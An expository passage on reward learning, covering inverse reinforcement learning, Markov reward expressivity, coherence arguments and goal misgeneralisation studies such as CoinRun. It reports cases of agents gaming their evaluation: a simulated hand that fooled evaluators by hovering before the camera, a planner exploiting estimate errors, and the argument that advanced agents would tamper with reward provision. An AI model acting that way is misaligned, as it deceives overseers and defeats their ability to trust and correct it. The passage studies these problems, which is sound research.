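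The obvious response is that the degenerate explanations are contrived and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation. So a program for any compatible pair is also, with a short addition, a program for the policy.
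2. Given a program for the policy, we need only a few more lines of code to produce each degenerate pair.
3. Therefore, each degenerate pair is almost as simple as the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

A similar argument applies to the last row of the table. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so "she wants to lose" is about as simple as "she wants to win". Watching more people wouldn't help by itself, since we could use the same construction on a list of all their policies.

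The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which the normal explanation of the beginner had a one-character name and every other explanation was enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the normal explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't single out the normal explanation, because the degenerate ones are still about as simple as any explanation that fits the behaviour.

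One reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or judged them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were bad. This would be strong evidence if a variable labelled "chance of winning" did represent that. A human brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what its parts represent.

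We could also watch Alice play when she knows which cards Bob has. If she calls only when she can beat him, we would say she wants the money. This inference is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about her planner, that she isn't perverse, as well as on the evidence.

Another approach is to learn the reward function and the person's biases together. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. The method can detect impatience because the researchers specified how an impatient person would behave. If the person has a bias they didn't specify, the method may attribute its effects to her preferences.

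Armstrong and Mindermann think we need explicit normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. But people disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them in 1974, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who builds in such assumptions therefore has to take a position on questions like whether certainty is worth paying for.

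### What observers can recover if they assume good planning

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning avoid these difficulties by assuming that the agent plans well, apart from some random variation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work together with similar methods in economics. In the usual model, an agent in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the total value of the action, including its expected later effects. So if π(a|s) is the probability that she chooses a, then for any two actions a and b

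ln[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 80% of days and a back road on 20%. The motorway is then worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than the back road. We can't tell from this whether she likes driving on motorways or just wants to get home sooner. We can even use the logarithms of her choice probabilities as immediate rewards, −0.22 for the motorway and −1.61 for the back road, and suppose she gains nothing by looking ahead. This model fits her behaviour perfectly, but it predicts that she will still take the motorway on 80% of days if roadworks bring traffic there to a standstill.

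Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in 2000 that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and researchers have since described exactly which ones do. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if we know the discount factor and how actions affect later states, expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential, an amount attached to each state that cancels out when the agent compares actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. It adds that we cannot use behaviour to infer rewards in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

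We can select one reward function from those that fit the behaviour by fixing some of its values in advance. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of online serialised fiction. Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero, and used this to separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next one. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because the model can fit perfectly even if the assumption is wrong. For instance, stopping at a cliffhanger may annoy a reader, in which case its reward would be less than zero.

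New environments provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that we can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The roadworks are an informal example, since they distinguish a commuter who enjoys the motorway from one who wants to get home. But if the commuter hasn't heard about the roadworks, she will take the motorway as usual, and we may wrongly conclude that she enjoys it.

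Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. The alternative is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. With some further restrictions on what the servers could believe, they inferred how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. As with Henry, the researchers had to know either the reward or the beliefs to infer the other.

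But an observer may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly looks for a reward function that leads a player in a game to respond to the other players in approximately the same way as the true reward function would. This is easier than recovering the true reward, but it can still be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

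### Learning from people's judgements

A designer can also ask people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Typically, a person watches two clips of a robot and says which is better. The designer assumes that the person tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats such comparisons, like demonstrations, as evidence that may leave several reward functions equally plausible.

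For example, if all the clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward at every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total. But it can change the best policy, as it did for the robot in the maze. The designer can tell the two rewards apart by asking about clips of different lengths. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that some of its data sets lacked the comparisons needed to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

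That work also considers people who judge clips by regret, meaning how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. If the designer wrongly assumes that these people are adding up rewards, the learned function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. A robot trained on it may still behave well, but the function combines what people want with facts about the environment, so it may reward the wrong actions if the environment changes.

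People may also base their judgements on mistaken beliefs about what happened. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, because evaluators watching the video sometimes thought it was holding the ball. In 2024, Lang and colleagues showed that if we know what evaluators believe when they see only part of what happened, their feedback sometimes determines their values up to a constant. In other realistic cases, their values remain partly ambiguous however much feedback they give.

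Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, generalise this result. They assume that an evaluator's feedback is a sum over features of the robot's behaviour. Each feature contributes how much of it she believes is present, multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose she values grasping the ball at 10. She watches a video in which the hand only appears to grasp the ball, believes that it did, and gives it 10. If the designer knows what she believed, he can attribute the 10 to grasping and give the robot no reward for only appearing to grasp.

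If no video makes her think the table is scratched, her feedback would be the same whether she valued scratches at −4 or 4. But if another video makes her think the robot grasped the ball and scratched the table, she will give it 6, and the designer can subtract the 10 she gives for the grasp to get −4. It doesn't matter whether she is right about either video. The ambiguity disappears if the designer can express the actual features of every possible episode as weighted sums of the features she believes she sees in different videos. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete if it leaves no ambiguity.

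The designer can't get this model from her feedback alone. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model always fits. Its only feature is goodness, and it specifies how much goodness each episode contains and how much she believes each video shows. But the designer would already have to know her values to write that trivial model down.

Lang and Forré show that the designer can use a model with different features from those of the person giving feedback, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the correct model allows. He could therefore include many features that she might care about, without knowing which ones she does. But with more features, he needs her feedback on a wider range of videos to work out how much she values each. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to supply the features, though they haven't tested this. If the features can't express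 something she cares about, such as how much noise the robot makes, the designer may mistake her dislike of the noise for a dislike of how the robot grasps the ball.

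## What a reward function can depend on and what it can express

A designer can know exactly what he wants from a robot and still be unable to write a reward function for it, because a reward function can depend only on what its inputs record. He has to decide whether the reward should depend on where the robot is, what it has just done, or everything that has happened so far. If he has several aims, he also has to combine them into one number.

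### States, transitions and histories

Three platforms stand in a circle. At each step a robot can stay where it is or move clockwise to the next platform, and its designer wants it to keep circling. If the reward depends only on the robot's state, which here is the platform it is on, no reward function makes circling better than every alternative. At least one platform has a reward as high as any other's, and a robot that starts there does at least as well by staying there as by circling. The designer can solve this by rewarding transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. If every move earns 1 and staying earns 0, circling is the best policy. Rewarding moves instead of platforms solves the problem in the same way that splitting "home" solved Maurice's.

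Rewards on states and rewards on transitions are both Markov rewards, because they depend only on the current step. Some aims require information about earlier steps. Suppose a robot should water a plant once a day, but its state records only where it is and whether it is holding the watering can. The second watering of the day then looks the same as the first, so a reward that distinguishes them has to depend on the robot's history.

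Assigning rewards to whole histories doesn't by itself let a designer express more than assigning them to single transitions. In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), a reward function covers paths of any length, but if we cut a path in two at any state, the rewards of the parts must add up to the reward of the whole. We can keep cutting until only single transitions are left, so their rewards determine the rewards of all longer paths. The watering reward breaks this rule, because a day with two waterings is worth less than the sum of its parts.

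### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always gives the better gamble over the history so far. They prove that a Markov reward fits these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

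Four of these axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness is demanding here, because the designer may never have compared a late parcel with a scuffed wall. Continuity requires that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. For example, if he ranks two safe deliveries above one, and one above an injury, there must be some risk of injury at which he would be indifferent between attempting two deliveries and making one safely. A designer who gives safety absolute priority would not accept any such risk for an extra delivery, so his preferences violate continuity.

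The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when we add the same transition t to the beginning of two histories, A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary from one transition to another. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, the gap of 6 shrinks to 5.4. An earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom using only preferences. Without discounting, it says that if A and B are equally likely, the designer doesn't mind which of them begins with an extra minute's wait.

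When all five axioms hold, there is a reward function r such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every transition t and history h. If we apply this to each transition in turn, we get the discounted return.

The first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. We can define the reward for each new transition as the utility it adds to the history so far, and these rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. But a robot with limited memory may not be able to compute this reward. The fifth axiom lets the designer use a reward that doesn't depend on earlier transitions.

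Whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom depends on what a transition includes. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe things that the agent doesn't, and the more the designer observes, the easier the axiom is to satisfy. If the designer's observations include how often the plant has had water today, the watering goal satisfies it. So under the theorem, whether a Markov reward can express a goal depends partly on what the designer observes.

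*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but contrasts the goals covered by the theorem with those of living things. A bacterium moves towards food and regulates its acidity within its lifetime, and these goals serve another that spans generations. The paper treats open-ended evolution as a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis wasn't meant to describe. This limits the scope of the hypothesis but doesn't affect a designer who has already stated his preferences.

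### Two choices that must differ

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task that no Markov reward can express. An agent chooses left or right at each of two junctions. The acceptable policies are the two whose choices differ, left then right (LR) and right then left (RL). Let x be the reward for a choice at the first junction and y the reward for a choice at the second.

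| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LR | yes | x(left) + γy(right) |
| RL | yes | x(right) + γy(left) |
| LL | no | x(left) + γy(left) |
| RR | no | x(right) + γy(right) |

The values of LR and RL have the same sum as the values of LL and RR, because each sum contains all four rewards once. Suppose LR and RL are both optimal, with value v. Their values add up to 2v, so the values of LL and RR do too. Neither LL nor RR can be worth more than v, so both are worth v, and all four policies are optimal. Even if the two acceptable policies need not both be optimal, the designer can't make both better than both unacceptable ones, because the two sums would then differ. Changing the discount doesn't help.

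This task violates the fifth axiom. The designer wants the agent to turn right after a left turn and left after a right turn, so changing the first turn reverses his preference about the second.

He can repair the reward by including the first choice in the second state. "At the second junction" becomes two states, "at the second junction after turning left" and "at the second junction after turning right". He can then give a reward of 1 for turning right after a left, 1 for turning left after a right, and 0 for everything else. LR and RL are now worth γ each, and LL and RR are worth 0.

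Computer scientists call this state augmentation, and it is a redescription in the same sense as before. The junction is no different, but the designer now counts two ways of arriving there as different states. He has a better justification than Herb had for splitting "Fiat", because the task refers to the earlier choice. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for constructing states that resolves the case. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds the necessary information automatically once the designer has written his reward as a logical formula about the past.

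The repair makes learning harder. An agent that keeps a complete record of its choices and has passed ten such junctions could be in any of 1,024 states at the eleventh, and what it learns in one doesn't automatically apply to the others. This is one reason Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards instead of letting rewards depend on everything. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known environment or reports that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* notes that a negative answer can show a designer that his states leave out something the task needs.

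Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common. For example, suppose an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If its state is only its position, no Markov reward can express this task. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

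In another of their examples, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, so both have the same value under any reward. Bowling and colleagues respond that the designer has no preference of the kind they are discussing, since both policies produce the same histories. That is reasonable if the designer cares only about what happens. But he may want a robot that would stop for a child even if no child ever appears, and a reward limited to what happens in this environment can't express that preference.

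### Combining several aims

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a stricter test, under which a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. A designer who only wants one particular policy to be optimal can reward exactly what that policy does. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward's ranking of the other policies matters too.

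Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two villages. One policy delivers 8 a day to the north village and 2 to the south, another delivers 2 and 8, and a third delivers 5 to each. The designer judges a policy by how many parcels the worse-served village gets, so he prefers the third. If he instead scores each policy by a weighted sum of the two villages' deliveries, with fixed weights, the third policy's score is the average of the other two whatever the weights, so it can't beat both.

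Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Apart from special cases, then, no Markov reward can express three other natural ways of combining aims: giving one absolute priority, counting how many reach a minimum level, and maximising one while keeping another above a threshold.

Thresholds also conflict with independence, which Bowling and colleagues show with an example similar to this one. A designer wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than one expected collision a month. A cautious policy makes 50 deliveries with 1 expected collision, and a reckless one makes 100 with 2, so he prefers the cautious one. If a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all that month, the cautious policy gives 25 expected deliveries and 0.5 expected collisions, and the reckless one gives 50 and 1. Both now meet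 the limit, so he prefers the reckless one.

Penalizing collisions doesn't reproduce his original preference, because no size of penalty makes the cautious policy better than both alternatives. If a collision subtracts as much reward as 40 deliveries add, the reckless policy is best. If it subtracts as much as 60 deliveries add, staying in the garage is best.

Skalse and Abate treat cases like this as a limitation of reward functions, while Bowling and colleagues say that such constraints don't always fit their notion of a goal. The mathematics is compatible with both views. A designer who uses the limit as a rough way of saying that collisions are bad should probably replace it with a penalty for each collision and accept the resulting behavior. If the limit is a legal requirement on expected collisions, he has good reason to keep it and use one of the existing training methods that handle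 constraints directly. Methods also exist for many of the other aims that a single Markov reward can't express.

### Caution and what might have happened

Risk aversion is similarly hard to express. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has a higher expected return. For a single choice, we could represent this preference by making utility grow more slowly than reward, for instance as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that this doesn't work for reward that accumulates over time. If two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a positive linear transformation of the other.

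An example from Bowling and colleagues shows why. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If the designer cares enough about a steady total, the agent should choose 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1. Its best choice depends on what it has already earned, and the state may not record that. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem, which is again a redescription. Skalse and Abate's result also fails in environments that branch like a tree, where only one path leads to each final state, so that state already records the history.

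Skalse and Abate call their last class modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a designer may want a robot always to be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. This resembles the mother's wish that the child who lost the toss could have won it. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms the robot couldn't return from and penalise entering them. But the same list may be wrong in another building where someone has fitted a one-way door. Each environment has a Markov reward that ranks policies correctly, but except in trivial cases no single reward does so in all of them. To choose the right reward, the designer would have to know the environment in detail before training, and one purpose of reinforcement learning is to avoid needing that knowledge.

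### When two reward functions are equivalent

Some differences between reward functions make no difference to what an agent should do. Multiplying every reward by 3 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious change, potential-based shaping, which designers use to give an agent earlier feedback. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

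F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Suppose a robot can move from a start state to a middle state, and from there either back to the start or on to a goal that ends the task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer gives the middle state a potential of 5 and the other states a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
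| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| middle to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| middle to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

The robot now gets a reward after its first step. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the new one. Going to the middle and back adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the trip. In general, the robot loses whatever it gained by entering a state when it leaves that state, and every policy's return changes by the same amount, the negative of the starting state's potential.

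If the designer instead gives a reward of 4.5 for each arrival at the middle and subtracts nothing for leaving, shuttling between start and middle forever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7. Going straight to the goal is worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5, so the robot's best policy is never to finish. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that don't come from a potential. They also prove that, when we know nothing more about the environment, only potential-based shaping and positive linear transformations are guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

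This explains when a designer can add a constant to every reward without changing the best policy. In a task that never ends, adding c is the same as giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ). In a maze, the exit ends the task and must have a potential of 0, so adding 2 to the reward for every step is not shaping and can change the best policy.

Another kind of change to a reward function preserves its ranking of policies in one environment but may not in another. Suppose a robot slips half the time it crosses a wet floor. A reward of −4 for slipping and 0 for staying upright has the same expected value as a reward of −2 for every crossing, so both rank policies identically. But when the floor dries and slips become rare, the expected reward for crossing rises to nearly 0 under the first reward function and stays at −2 under the second.

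In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue these changes and work out which ones make no difference to each kind of evidence about a reward and to each use of the reward. A designer can then check whether the ambiguity his evidence leaves about the reward matters for his intended use.

For example, someone using the original reward would be indifferent between a clip of the robot waiting at the start and a clip of it moving to the middle, while someone using the shaped reward would prefer the second. Comparing clips can therefore distinguish two reward functions that have the same optimal policy, but a designer who only wants a good policy doesn't need to know which is correct. Similarly, the preferences in Bowling and colleagues' theorem determine the reward up to a positive scale factor,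 but only because they rank every history, including unfinished ones.

### Coherence arguments about artificial agents

Some writers on AI safety have used arguments from decision theory, known as coherence arguments, to predict what advanced artificial agents will be like. They argue that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. They conclude that capable agents will maximise expected utility, and often that such agents will be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

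Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* objects to the last step. If utility can depend on whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, just as any choices satisfy the axioms under unlimited redescription. A robot that twitches aimlessly is then as coherent as one that plays excellent chess. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence excludes no behaviour.

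Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step. It argues that no theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't show that an agent who violates its axioms will lose anything.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. Suppose a program that buys for a museum can't rank a painting against a manuscript, and still can't when £100 is added to either one. It might swap the painting and £100 for the manuscript, then swap the manuscript for the painting alone, and end up £100 poorer. But it can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. It then avoids a dominated strategy here, even though its preferences are still incomplete. We could redescribe the program as maximising a utility that depends on its past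 trades, but that wouldn't help us predict what it would buy next.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One way to establish a connection is to restrict what utility may depend on. Limiting it to Markov rewards isn't enough, since a designer can still reward exactly what a policy does in each state. But suppose the robot on the three platforms uses up battery charge when it moves, and its utility depends only on its final platform and remaining charge, with more charge always better. A full circle then leaves it on the same platform with less charge. No utility function of this kind fits a robot that chooses to go round, so the claim that the robot is coherent can now be false.

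The restriction is an assumption about the agent, though, and some agents don't fit it. A security robot on patrol, for example, should circle. Anyone who predicts that artificial agents will be coherent in the restricted sense needs a reason to think they will care about things like charge and position, and not about their own movements. That reason has to come from how people build and train the agents, because it doesn't follow from the theorems.

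Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still support a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. This is most plausible for an agent that already cares about something scarce. A robot that wants to save charge has a reason to stop going in circles, but one that cares only about circling does not.

### Agency and frames of reference

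In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a further decision, and they call the four decisions together a frame of reference.

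The agent's boundary is the clearest case. If a program uses a neural network to process camera images before it selects an action, we can count the whole network as part of the agent, or only its last few layers. If we count only the last few, the earlier layers belong to the environment, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change. The source of an action also depends on which variables we include in our causal account, and adaptation depends on what we count as a change in behaviour. For example, a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts if we count giving different responses to different inputs, but not if we require the policy itself to change.

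Abel and colleagues note that any behaviour is consistent with the goal of maximising a reward that is zero everywhere. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle to exclude such goals, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

But a judgement can depend on a standard without the standard being arbitrary. If we attribute to a working thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn up the heating when we open a window in winter. We can predict what the broken one will do just from knowing that its output is stuck, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Someone who wants to predict what each will do therefore has a reason to attribute a goal only to the working one. Abel and colleagues mention this kind of usefulness,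 which Dennett proposed, as one possible way to choose a frame. They leave open which ways are defensible, and they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame or a proof of their claim.

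## Which goal a trained agent has acquired

A designer who has chosen a reward function and trained a robot on it may still not know what the robot is aiming at. Part of the trouble is that "the agent's objective" can mean four things:

- the intended goal, which is what the designer wants, such as parcels that arrive undamaged
- the training reward, which is the number the learning program receives
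- the behavioural objective, which is the goal that best describes what the trained agent does, including in situations it never met in training
- the represented goal, which is some part of the agent's inner workings that records what to aim for and steers its choices

The simulated hand that learned to hover between the ball and the camera earned approval without grasping anything, so its training reward did not match the intended goal. A represented goal can also differ from the behavioural objective. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several surgical plans, a second program estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system minimises an explicit quantity, but its behaviour depends just as much on which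 plans the language model proposes. If it considered an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it would pick plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as cleaning the operating theatre all day and never operating. They don't expect it to find cunning ways of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case in which the behavioural objective differs from the training reward comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past pits and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, but because the coin is always at the far right, the goals "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same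 reward on every level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. An agent that fell into the first pit would also score badly, but because it had lost its skills.

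An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so we need to know how often. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin on 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right, with some jumping, collected it on 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and pits. On one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, and found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. The coin may therefore have had a little influence on what their agents did.

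"Reach the end" is only one description of what the agents had learned. They might have been heading for the wall that closes every level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases, so "move right" is a better description than "go to the wall".

The same test showed a conflict between the two components used in the training method, an actor that selects the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. When the agent went through the wall, the critic's estimate fell but the actor carried on. Someone who had looked inside the agent and taken the critic's estimates for its goal would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. The critic isn't really a represented goal, because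 it helps to train the actor but doesn't choose moves. Still, the example shows how easily an observer could pick the wrong component.

In CoinRun, slightly varying the coin's position during training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. A maze task required more variation. The reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and Langosco and colleagues scattered it over a larger and larger region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

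This remedy works only if the designer has noticed that the coin and the end of the level coincide. Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove that requirement. Their program used levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between two pictures, one typical of each candidate. After further training, the agent collected the coin on 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without the person's answer, collected it on 65.42%. These results are for a company's own unpublished algorithm on one game. The person's answer also distinguishes only between the candidates the program produced. If the two goals that mattered had been "coin" and "round yellow object", those pictures would not have separated them.

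### How training selects among goals

Sometimes there is no fact about which goal training should have produced. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the reward function was equally compatible with both.

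In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way, before opening the last chest, to collect keys it could never use. Collecting keys had been useful only as a means of opening chests, but it had become part of the agent's behavioural objective.

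An agent with a low score may have a different goal, or it may just be playing badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked which was the case in the chests game and two cheese mazes, varying how many of the training levels distinguished the true goal from a substitute. Agents that missed the true goal still scored well on the substitute, although no agent had been rewarded for it.

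The most systematic study is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on another object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

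These agents mostly ranked objects consistently, though training never required them to. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The prediction was right 89.73% of the time for pairs they hadn't used to calculate the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, even though both groups used similar kinds of image-processing network. A designer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which features an agent will pick up.

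Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on the object raises those values until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplified version below, the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
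| red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the second round of training starts with "cross" already worth 2. Only 2 more are needed to reach the target, so black and cross gain 1 each. The agent values a red ring at 2 and a black ring at 1, so it will tend to choose the red one, although its most recent rewards were all for a black object. In the real agents too, values from the first round persisted, and features that appeared in both rounds grew stronger and held back the growth of new ones.

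Brown and Young's full model predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds of training even when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. They used one type of network in one kind of maze, and ran each agent's training only once. Within those limits, the best description of an agent's goal was a list of weighted features, much like the list of motivating properties that Pettit would use to decide when two outcomes differ.

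### Near and distant targets of reward

Moving the coin separated two possible goals by putting them in different places in the level. Other possible goals are steps in a single chain of causes. When the delivery robot leaves a parcel on a doorstep, a camera registers it, a program sends a reward, and the robot's memory stores the reward's value. In training, these events always happen together. A robot that had learned to aim at the camera's reading would earn as much reward as one that aimed at delivering the parcel, until it could hold a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera.

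Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run into this ambiguity itself. The robot, for example, might infer its goal from the rewards it receives. It may hypothesize that the goal is to deliver parcels, or that the goal is for the reward to be sent. If it tries the photograph, a reward arrives although there is no parcel, which counts against the parcel hypothesis and fits the reward hypothesis. Since all its evidence about the goal consists of rewards, "no observation can refute" the idea that the reward was the goal all along.

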